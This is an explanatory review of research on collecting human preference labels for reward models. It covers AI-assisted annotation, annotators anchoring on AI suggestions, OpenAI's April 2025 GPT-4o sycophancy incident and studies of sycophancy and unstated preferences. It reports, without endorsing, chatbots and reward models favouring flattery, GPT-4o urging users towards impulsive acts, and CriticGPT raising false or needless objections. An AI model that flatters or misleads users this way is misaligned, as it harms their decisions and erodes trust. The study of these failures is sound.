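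| Help for annotators | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before the new annotation | 71.0 | – |
| None | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Notes | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Notes and tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The gain from unaided checking is smaller than the 0.6-point difference between the sets, so it may only reflect the choice of pairs. Notes added another 0.7 points, barely more than that difference. Tools added a further 2.1 points, which is much harder to explain that way.

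The experiment does not show which tool helped most, because annotators received search engines and AI models together. They may also have relied heavily on the AI. To save time, a language model marked answers to objective questions as correct or incorrect before an annotator read them. Annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, and ten seconds is hardly enough to read two long answers. Still, the annotators seem to have contributed something, since filtering data with language models alone added only 0.1 points in a related test.

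### What the score measures

The score is an average across several public tests of reward models. In most, a reward model rates two or more answers to the same prompt and is correct if it gives the highest rating to the answer marked as best. A gain of 3.2 points means roughly three more correct choices in every hundred.

Many of these choices depend on whether an answer is correct. Two of the tests use questions with known answers in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science, and another includes pairs in which a small wording change introduced a factual error. Search engines and AI models are good at catching such errors. But honesty also depends on whether a model had grounds for what it said, and good judgement often concerns questions that nobody can look up, so the average could rise by 3.2 points without any improvement on honesty or good judgement.

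Some of the tests also take their correct answers from AI. In one, GPT-4 rated the responses and people checked its ratings. Annotators who consult similar models might produce labels that match such a test better only because they have picked up the models' preferences.

Finally, a reward model can choose well between existing answers and still be a poor guide for training. Liu and colleagues warn that improvements on RewardBench often fail to carry over to other tests. When they trained language models with their finished reward models, one based on Llama 3.1 averaged 40.9 on four tests of chat ability, compared with 34.4 using the best earlier reward model they tried. But the reward models also differed in the amount of data and in many other ways, so this comparison does not show how much the annotators' tools contributed.

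### Criticism written by a model

OpenAI had already tried giving annotators more specific help by training CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that points out problems in code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Much stronger models have since replaced CriticGPT, but the study is still useful because it compared people with and without help, and counted false alarms as well as errors.

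Contractors created code with known errors by inserting subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. They described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. A second set contained mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself and that people had already caught in its answers.

Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Some wrote their reviews from scratch, while others started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them. Without knowing who had written each review, judges checked whether it mentioned the known bug, missed any serious problems or included false ones.

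CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than people working alone. On the natural mistakes, people with its help wrote much more complete reviews than people without it, and judges preferred the assisted reviews 60.4% of the time. However, judges preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to unassisted human ones at a similar rate, 62.8%, and the assisted reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's.

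People helped mainly by removing false problems. CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people working alone did. Reviewers who used it deleted many of its comments, and their rate of such complaints fell in between. In one sample, CriticGPT correctly flagged that a program's security check could let someone open files outside a permitted folder. It then criticised the program for opening files only for reading, although the user had not asked to write to them.

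The researchers also tried a critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly unrelated to code, that one annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the criticism in front of them. In 24% of these cases, they said the criticism had revealed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without criticism, second annotators gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. But the 24% figure covers only answers the critic had flagged, and nobody had an independent record of which ones were really flawed. The difference could come from real errors, from the critic selecting weaker answers, or from persuasive criticism.

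In a test with known answers, however, criticism from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve contractors' choices. They had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem worked, without running either one. The test was demanding because the solutions were hard to find and their errors hard to spot.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a coding model on the assisted labels. They warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones, which could make RLHF less effective.

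### Showing evidence without a verdict

The form of the help can determine whether annotators use it well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that people may always defer to an AI assistant if they are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at the same company by asking people to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Carefully chosen human raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate.

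The AI assistant broke a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It repeated this 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that reached the most common verdict. On its own, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time. People working without it were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

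However, the human majority vote was more accurate than the assistant on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower (71.3% compared with 60.5%). Using the human verdicts for these sentences and the assistant's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave separate groups ten forms of help, each with a different combination of search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. People relied too much on the assistant when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict. Those who saw only search results and quotations did better where the assistant was right and no worse where it was wrong. With this kind of help for the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

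This result fits the Skywork experiment, in which the most successful set-up included search engines. It also suggests that CriticGPT's ready-written comments were a risky form of help, because reviewers saw a conclusion before examining the code themselves.

But the benefit faded as people gained practice. Evidence alone stopped improving their accuracy, and the forms of help that led them towards a verdict became harmful. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep adapting the help they provide. A collector who tests an assistant only on new annotators could easily overestimate its value for a long project such as Skywork's, which lasted nine months.

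### How far AI suggestions pull labels

The main objection to AI help is that annotators may repeat the AI's judgments instead of giving their own. A developer would then be paying people to approve a model's output while believing it had collected their preferences. Measuring this effect requires a comparison group that does the same task without AI help.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran such an experiment with 410 annotators and registered their hypotheses in advance. The main task used 200 quotations from community discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Annotators chose which of 20 themes applied to each quotation, such as mistrust of vaccines or wanting life to return to normal. One group worked without AI help. The other three saw GPT-4's suggestions, each in a different form: plain text, text marked as coming from AI, or labels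 already highlighted. Five people in each group labelled each quotation.

| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels that at least three of five annotators chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested labels that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the human majority | 0.47 | 0.79 (text suggestions) |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model suggests more of the right labels and fewer wrong ones. GPT-4 seemed to have become much more accurate because the human labels used to score it had moved towards its own labels, which had not changed. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this shift, and highlighting the suggestions in advance produced the most unanimous agreement.

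The change could also affect what someone learned from the data. Annotators found four quotations in which people said they had based their decision about vaccination on data when working without help, and 19 when they had GPT-4's text suggestions. Either number could be closer to what the speakers meant, because the task had no answer key. The experiment therefore shows that the AI changed the annotators' answers, but not that it made them worse.

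Annotators took an average of 54 seconds on each quotation without help and between 66 and 79 seconds with it, partly because the assisted groups had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. The assisted groups felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple checks of understanding about as often as the unassisted group. A collector who relied on annotators' confidence or agreement would have concluded that the help was working.

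Consulting a second model may not give annotators an independent opinion. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 agreed with each other more (F1 of 0.62) than either agreed with the unaided human majority (0.47 and 0.44).

Shared advice can make a group less accurate even when it makes each member more accurate. Suppose five annotators are each right 75% of the time and make independent errors. Their majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all copy an AI model that is right 85% of the time, each person's accuracy rises by ten points, but the majority's falls to 85%. Real annotators already share some mistakes, so the loss may be smaller. In the Google DeepMind study, voting raised unaided accuracy by only 5.5 points.

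Some of the evidence from Liu and colleagues on the Skywork team has the same problem. They had people relabel pairs and compared the results with earlier human labels. People without AI tools matched 81% of the earlier labels on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. People working with language models matched 87% and 77%. But annotators had used AI tools to make the earlier labels, so the comparison favours AI help. Even so, agreement on subjective questions was only one percentage point higher with AI help, which gives little reason to expect it to improve labels for taste or judgement.

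Schroeder and colleagues studied themes in conversations, using crowdworkers who often disagreed and models that are now old. Specialists comparing chatbot answers might resist suggestions better, or newer models might persuade them more. Teams collecting preferences can test this by withholding AI help on a random share of items and comparing the labels. They can also include some deliberately wrong suggestions. If annotators give the wrong label more often when it is suggested than when they work unaided, the suggestions are causing mistakes.

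Annotators could also record a first choice before seeing any AI advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of requirement reduced over-reliance. The extra step adds time to every judgement but gives the collector a label that the AI did not influence. Showing the model's confidence is less promising. Schroeder's team suggest that it might reduce the AI's influence on annotators, but in the DeepMind study, confidence was among the information that led people to rely too much on the assistant.

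### When two annotators discuss an answer

Help from another person avoids dependence on AI, but one annotator can still lead another into a mistake. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EditScore*, used discussion to build a test for models that judge edited images. Two experts in generative AI compared five attempts at the same instruction, such as changing a photograph's background. They discussed the images as they worked and agreed on separate rankings for how well the edits followed the instruction, for consistency (leaving the rest of the image unchanged) and for overall quality.

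To test this method, the researchers compared four experts working alone with four pairs who discussed the same images. The table shows how often all four experts, or all four pairs, gave the same answer.

| Quality | Experts alone | Pairs | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction | 90.29% | 93.33% | 3.04 |
| Consistency | 82.88% | 95.00% | 12.12 |
| Overall quality | 79.06% | 90.32% | 11.26 |

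Luo and colleagues attribute the large gain in consistency to small faults that one person can easily miss, such as a slightly distorted background. Once a partner points out the fault, both can see it. This is plausible, but overall quality depends more on taste, and agreement on it rose almost as much. Pairs also took longer, and two people looked at every image. The researchers did not test whether single experts would have done as well with more time, or whether combining two separate rankings would have worked without discussion.

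The agreement is between pairs that worked separately, so it can't have risen just because the more forceful partner won each argument. If 80% of experts prefer image A and 20% prefer image B, two experts chosen at random will agree 68% of the time. If the more forceful partner always wins, regardless of which image they prefer, 80% of pairs will still choose A, and separate pairs will agree no more often than individuals did. For agreement to rise, discussion has to shift different pairs toward the same image.

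That direction may not be correct. If the partner with the more common view always wins, 96% of pairs will choose A, and two pairs will agree about 92% of the time. The result is the same whether the minority overlooked a fault in B or simply liked a different style. In the second case, discussion would have removed a real difference in preference from the data.

The researchers also compared each pair's rankings with the majority of all rankings and found at least 97% agreement on average for each quality. But experts working alone already matched the majority at least 95% of the time. The majority can also be wrong, so edited images with faults the researchers had inserted would have been a better test of accuracy.

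Collectors can learn more from a discussion if both annotators record their choices beforehand and afterwards write down anything that changed their minds. If someone changes a ranking because a partner noticed that a face in the background had moved, anybody can check the image to see whether it did. If the partner only argued that the colours looked better, the collector should probably keep both original answers.

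## User ratings in a released product: GPT-4o in April 2025

Users of a released chatbot label its answers when they press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but they do so without the instructions, tools and discussion time that collectors can give paid annotators. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, after training it partly on these ratings. Four days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because it was too sycophantic.

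OpenAI described the incident twice, briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called the first account "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, which reminded him of a good report on a technical outage. Neither account includes the ratings or the details of the reward, so outsiders cannot test OpenAI's explanation of the cause.

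### What the update changed

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, follow its Model Spec, and are liked by users. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The ratings were one of several suspected causes, and OpenAI did not report any experiment that removed only the ratings.

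In its first account, OpenAI had attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and described thumbs ratings as a normal part of training. It did not mention that the update had added a new signal.

OpenAI did not publish the weights it used, but a hypothetical example shows how an extra signal can reverse the result of training. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the candid answer trails by 0.2 points, and reinforcement learning starts to favour flattery. With enough training, this can lead to over-optimisation, where answers become more flattering than even the users who pressed thumbs-up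 would want.

### What the tests showed before release

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally gave good results, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec discourages it, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

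OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' unease was enough reason to hold back a model with good results. It released the model, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on similar evidence. OpenAI assesses these tests using thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will probably do well in a test that counts their ratings. The expert testers had a better chance of noticing the problem because they compared the model with the behaviour OpenAI wanted.

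The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

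OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block one, even if users in an A/B test liked the model. It said it would give more weight to testers' impressions, announce even small updates and let volunteers try some models early. In the first account, OpenAI had said it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It wrote both accounts within days of the withdrawal, so they describe its plans but not their results.

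### How a user's rating differs from an annotator's label

A user might describe a quarrel with a colleague and ask ChatGPT to improve an angry email. A flattering answer would praise the email and sharpen its wording, while a candid one would suggest that the user might have misread the colleague.

Users choose whether to rate an answer, whereas a paid annotator judges every item in the task. This can make user ratings unrepresentative. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with the candid answer but only 1% of them rate it, while 5% of the dissatisfied users do. Then 0.7% of all users press thumbs-up and 1.5% press thumbs-down, so about 68% of the ratings are negative even though most users are satisfied.

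Users who do rate the answer are judging their own conversation, and the candid answer criticises them. An annotator reading the same exchange has no stake in the quarrel. Some paid annotators write their own messages, as Anthropic's did, but they usually have less at stake than someone who came for help. Users also typically see only one answer, so a thumbs-up for the flattering email does not mean they would have rejected the candid one.

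The user usually gives the rating immediately, while still angry. Many annotators work quickly too, but a collector can tell them to check facts, or can ask them the same question again a few days later.

Finally, the user rates the answer before the colleague has read the email. Even if the quarrel then gets worse, the thumbs-up stays in the data unless the user returns to change it. Paid annotators don't see the consequences either, but the people collecting the ratings can ask them to consider what would probably happen next.

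### Whether paid annotators also reward agreement

Paying annotators does not remove the problem. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. Then they predicted the annotators' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, calculating the difference between the two answers' scores from a weight for each feature. They added the weight if answer A had more of the feature, subtracted it if B did and left it out if the two were equal. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in new comparisons, almost as many as a large reward model trained on the same data (about 72%).

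No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a weight of 0.24. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though assertiveness sometimes had a larger effect. Annotators also preferred truthful answers when the other features were equal.

The result may overstate how much annotators reward sycophancy, because GPT-4 labelled agreement with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs" as a single feature. For example, giving a vegetarian recipe to a user who asked for one matches the user's preference but is not sycophantic.

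In a second, more direct test of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They compared three kinds of answer: a convincing sycophantic answer that agreed with the user, a bare correction, and a correction with an explanation. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

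Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each sycophantic answer with a correction that included an explanation. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The researchers expected these crowdworkers' labels to be more reliable than those of people who believed the misconceptions, because the crowdworkers did not necessarily believe them. Users who held the false belief might therefore have chosen the sycophantic answer more often, though the experiment did not test this.

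The comparison was somewhat uneven because the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each sycophantic answer and kept the one that another reward model scored highest, but did not do the same for the corrections. The test therefore shows how annotators and reward models respond to unusually persuasive sycophancy, which optimisation might eventually produce.

Training on preferences does not fully explain sycophancy, however. Claude 2 showed some sycophancy before its reinforcement learning, and only some forms increased during it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 saved versions of open models from different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped a correct answer when a user objected, but every version with later training did so to some extent. That later training includes imitating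 example answers as well as learning from preferences, so human preference labels are unlikely to be the only cause.

### Whether users prefer sycophantic models

Several experiments support OpenAI's suggestion that users favour agreeable answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots. One endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, and the other was less agreeable. People rated the more agreeable chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Immediate ratings would therefore have favoured the chatbot that left people less willing to reconcile. However, the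 researchers measured only intentions and did not check whether people later apologised.

People may also like a sycophantic chatbot for reasons other than the usefulness of its advice. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their chosen chatbot understood them best, but they were not more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

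Making a chatbot even more agreeable does not necessarily make it more popular. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with it. They separately tested how often it gave the correct answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one.

| Instructions | Accuracy under pressure |
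|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% |
| None | 59.6% |
| Be mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Be strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

People rated their satisfaction with the most accurate version 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the version without instructions. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the uninstructed one. The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked its tone more than its disagreement. The accuracy scores came from factual questions, so the study does not show that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

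*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that extra sycophancy could reduce users' ratings. Its 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments and charitable giving, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported what the user was inclined to do. When the researchers increased this gap to 59 points, users found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Despite its sycophancy, the ordinary version made people's decisions more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

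Together, these studies suggest that users rate a chatbot lower when it is more candid than they expect, but do not always rate it higher when it is made more sycophantic. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's A/B test, in which users liked the more sycophantic model. The results may differ because the researchers made a model more sycophantic by instructing it to agree, which can be clumsy, whereas training on ratings could produce the particular kinds of agreement that users enjoy.

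### Preferred answers that seem less human

Even without flattery, people may prefer an answer that lacks another quality a developer wants, such as sounding human. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, compared AI answers with real ones from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. For each pair of answers, 100 university students who regularly used such sites chose which looked more like a real user's and which they would prefer to like or endorse.

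In 134 pairs, the AI answer was unedited language model output. Most students preferred it in 60.4% of these pairs but thought it looked more human in only 6.7%. The published percentages work out to about 74 pairs in which most students preferred the AI answer but thought the other looked more human. Students agreed fairly well about which answer they preferred (average kappa 0.67), so random answering does not explain this result.

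Zhang and colleagues also developed a method for removing excessive explanation from AI answers. After editing, the AI answer won 67.4% of comparisons on preference and 31.1% on seeming human. The preference result could be due to chance, but the change in how human the answers seemed was much larger. A developer who wanted natural-sounding answers would have missed most of this improvement by asking only which answer people preferred.

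The students answered both questions on the same page, so one answer may have influenced the other. They also said what they would endorse, rather than voting on a real website. The researchers analysed votes on the real sites and found that popular answers tended to have more emotional appeal and memorable wording, but not more explicit reasoning. Language models asked to write popular answers added much more explicit reasoning.

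### The case for user ratings, and safeguards

User ratings come from people with real needs and cover subjects that a collector might never think to include. They can also reveal failures that an annotator would miss, such as a program that does not work when the user runs it. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

No paid panel can match the scale of user ratings. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the incident. If one in 1,000 rated one answer each week, OpenAI would receive 500,000 ratings weekly, about three times as many labels as Anthropic used to train its reward models in 2022. That many ratings can reveal problems in rare languages or unusual tasks, but they cannot correct a bias that many users share.

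User feedback also helped expose the problem with GPT-4o after release. OpenAI did not say which kind of feedback was most informative. Written complaints may have shown what thumbs ratings did not, because users could explain what was wrong.

Researchers have tested some safeguards on models. Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. The reward model then selected less sycophantic answers, but still did much worse than a perfect judge of truth. Naveed and Fain's instruction to put accuracy first made the chatbot much more reliable under pressure, but lowered users' satisfaction. A developer who judged that instruction by user ratings would probably have removed it.

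OpenAI's promise to test separately for sycophancy deals with this conflict more directly, because users' approval alone can no longer justify a release. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure, since the people who continue using a product are often those who like it. Developers could instead ask a random sample of users to rate an answer again a week later, after they have sent the email or followed the advice it contained. They would learn more if the sample included people who had not rated the answer the first time.

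## Written criteria against learned preferences: evidence from 42 tasks

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of people's preferences can be put into words, using records of how people judged one another's work, such as votes for stories, paper acceptances and prizes. The answer affects how developers train models, because they can either collect human judgements or have another model score outputs against written criteria. Written criteria captured most of what the researchers could predict about people's choices. A model trained directly on the judgements did better in nearly every task, although much of its advantage may come from cues that have little to do with quality.

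### Votes, acceptances and prizes as labels

The dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts from mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. Spangher and colleagues divided it into 42 prediction tasks. Some involve decisions about single texts, such as whether a conference accepts a paper or a software project adopts a proposed change. Others involve experts' selections, such as prizes and places on a news site's homepage. The rest involve public reactions, such as upvotes, followers and citations.

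The researchers count 317 million judgements but have individual records of only about 16 million. The rest are available only as totals, and roughly 295 million of them come from two tasks (engagement with news outlets' tweets and upvotes for jokes).

These labels come from people making real decisions. Spangher and colleagues consider this an advantage over asking annotators, because people who know they are being observed tend to give judgements they can justify in words.

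However, the labels reflect more than quality. A story's votes depend partly on when the writer posted it. Software maintainers may reject good code because it doesn't fit their plans, and citations measure attention as well as merit. Most texts also have only one recorded outcome, so nobody can check whether the same people would make the same decision again.

### Programs, written criteria and a trained model

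The researchers compared three ways of predicting each judgement. The first uses only programs, which can check, for example, whether a software change makes a failing test pass. The second adds written criteria. A language model scores the text on each criterion, such as whether a story has good rhythm when read aloud or whether a proof includes every step of its reasoning. Another model then learns how much weight to give each score.

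The third predictor, the "full model", is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained directly on texts and people's judgements of them, much as a reward model is. The researchers also trained a version that received the criteria scores along with the text, and reported whichever did better.

To find criteria, the researchers used automatic methods, such as showing a language model texts with their outcomes and asking it what might explain the difference in outcomes. They also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guides and community rules.

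The researchers scored the predictors by AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen preferred text than to a randomly chosen text from the rest. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect predictor has an AUC of 1. The articulated share compares how far the criteria and the full model improve on guessing:

articulated share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

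One task was to predict which stories got more upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. The AUC was 0.665 with criteria and 0.792 for the full model. Guessing gives 0.5, so the articulated share is 0.165/0.292, or about 57% of the full model's improvement on guessing. The remaining 43% is the articulability gap. Programs alone reached 0.609, which is 37% of the full model's improvement.

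The articulated share describes only what the full model could predict, which may be much less than what people had in mind. Spangher and colleagues could check this for papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, because each paper had several reviewers. The average recommendation of half the reviewers predicted the conference's decision with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full model. A better full model would probably have lowered the share.

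### Correcting for spurious cues

A full model can also score well by relying on spurious cues. For example, if stories posted in the morning get more votes and tend to have a recognisable style, the model can use that style to guess the posting time. The researchers had already removed some of these cues from the texts, but the figures above precede their main correction, in which they listed between 22 and 70 cues for each task, estimated how much of the full model's score the cues could predict, and subtracted that part.

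| Outcome | AUC with criteria | Full model | Full model after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes | 0.665 | 0.792 | 0.737 |
| Paper citations | 0.724 | 0.884 | 0.773 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.668 | 0.777 | 0.654 |
| Accepted answers on a mathematics site | 0.632 | 0.644 | 0.579 |

With the corrected figures, the articulated share rises from 57% to 70% for story upvotes and from 58% to 82% for citations. In the other two rows, the full model no longer does better than the criteria. The full model kept an advantage in only three of the 13 tasks the researchers checked, and in one of those it was just 0.005.

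Spangher and colleagues consider the other ten results uninformative, because the correction also removes real quality that varies with a cue. If better stories are usually longer, correcting for length removes some of what made them better. The comparison also disadvantages the full model, because the figures for the written criteria appear to be uncorrected. In three tasks, repeating the correction with randomly shuffled cues still produced 42% to 73% of the drop, so much of the drop was a side effect of the method.

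Deciding which cues are spurious also takes judgement, and the researchers left the last step to a language model. For jokes, the list of spurious cues includes similarity to well-known jokes, which many people would count as a real fault. The corrected figures are therefore probably too low, and the uncorrected ones too high.

The evidence for a gap is strongest for story upvotes. In another check, adding the full model's score to a predictor that already used both the criteria and the spurious cues raised AUC by 0.099, about 34% of the full model's original improvement over guessing. For paper acceptance, the spurious cues alone predicted the outcome better than the criteria did, and Spangher and colleagues do not treat that gap as established.

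### Which judgements were easier to put into words

Before the main correction, written criteria captured about 61% of what the full model could predict in peer review and creative writing. The figure was about 85% for humour and 86–89% for code, mathematics, press releases and public comments on proposed regulations. These averages cover 19 tasks. The creative writing average comes entirely from two public votes, so it is weak evidence of what editors or prize juries prefer.

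The share that criteria captured also depended on the kind of judgement. Across 28 tasks, it was largest for experts' selections and smallest for public votes, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.011). In academia, the share was 64% for choosing papers to highlight at a conference, 61% for accepting papers and 58% for citations. The contrast was much larger in creative writing, where the full model was no better than criteria at predicting which very short stories an editor would choose for the annual Wigleaf Top 50.

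Editors have to defend their choices, so they may rely more on reasons they can state. But the Wigleaf task had only 1,568 stories, compared with 96,080 for story upvotes, so the full model may have had too few examples to learn the editors' taste. Spangher and colleagues report no overall link between the size of the training set and the corrected gap. Yet when they varied the amount of data for two question-and-answer tasks, the full model's advantage was close to zero with an eighth of the data and appeared only with more.

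The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision. The researchers connect this to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by belonging to a group and cannot fully state. However, they acknowledge in their appendix that the correlation mostly reflects the difference between experts' selections and public votes.

Communities may also share criteria but weigh them differently. When the researchers pooled moderators' decisions to remove posts from four Reddit forums, the criteria reached an AUC of only 0.606, compared with 0.889 for the full model. With weights fitted separately for each forum, the criteria reached between 0.696 and 0.837, so most of the gap between the criteria and the full model had come from using one set of weights for four sets of moderators. Fitting separate weights for each subfield did not help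 in eight other tasks, where there was often much less data.

Humour surprised the researchers, who had expected it to be among the hardest fields to put into words. Programs captured only about 30% of what the full model could predict, but criteria raised this to 85%. The two most useful criteria were whether a joke misdirects the reader before revealing the point and how likely people are to share it. The second comes close to asking the judge to predict the votes. A language model may have learned from the internet which jokes spread, but a person given the same criterion might not know how to apply it. After the correction for spurious cues, the criteria predicted joke upvotes better than the full model did.

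### Whether better criteria would close the gap

Spangher and colleagues tested several ways in which their criteria might have fallen short. For story upvotes, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668. They also estimated how much the criteria they had not found could add, using a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species:

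largest remaining gain = *G* × *μ* / (1 − *μ*)

Here *G* is the gain in AUC from the last round of searching and *μ* is the share of that round's proposals that were new. If the last round added 0.004 and 40% of its proposals were new, the remaining gain is at most 0.004 × 0.4/0.6, or about 0.003. The formula assumes that the search finds the most useful criteria first, so it would not account for a valuable criterion that language models rarely propose. In five tasks, including paper citations, the estimate was large enough that more searching might still narrow the gap.

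Better instructions for the judge added at most 0.05 to AUC, and using a different judge changed it by at most 0.031. Both effects are well below the uncorrected gap of 0.127 for story upvotes, but substantial compared with the corrected gap of 0.072.

The researchers did not test rubrics written by specialists for these tasks, and they acknowledge that such rubrics might capture more. However, the business experts' own criteria generally made predictions of the experts' scores less accurate.

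Two annotators also looked at 50 texts per task that the full model had scored much higher than the criteria had. They often described these texts as clear, surprising or new, but found it difficult to say more precisely what those qualities consisted of. Attempts to turn their descriptions into criteria closed no more than 0.025 of the gap.

Judging whether something is new also requires knowing what came before it. For citations, the researchers gave the criteria-based predictor information about how similar papers had done, without adding criteria, and this closed 46% of the gap. So part of what the criteria missed in that task was knowledge of the field, which a judge could look up. The same kind of information did not narrow the gap for joke upvotes.

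Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the gap, but they do not claim to have shown that it consists of tacit knowledge. Without records of individual voters, they cannot separate unstated preferences that people share from differences between individuals.

### What happens when criteria do the choosing

The researchers next had each predictor choose the best text from a group, such as several answers to the same question, and compared its choice with people's. The full model matched people's choice more often than the other predictor in 13 of 16 tasks. For story upvotes, its success rate was 6.1 percentage points higher. When only one predictor matched people's choice, it was the full model 1.5 times as often as the other predictor for stories and 4.4 times as often for citations.

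The researchers then tested whether choosing texts by written criteria loses preferences that nobody has written down. For each prompt, they gathered 18 texts written by language models and some written by real people. The text that the full model ranked first ranked above about 70% of the texts on the criteria, but the text ranked first on the criteria ranked above only about 60% on the full model. A text chosen at random would rank above about half. Choosing by the criteria therefore lost more of what the full model had learned than choosing by the full model lost of what the criteria measure.

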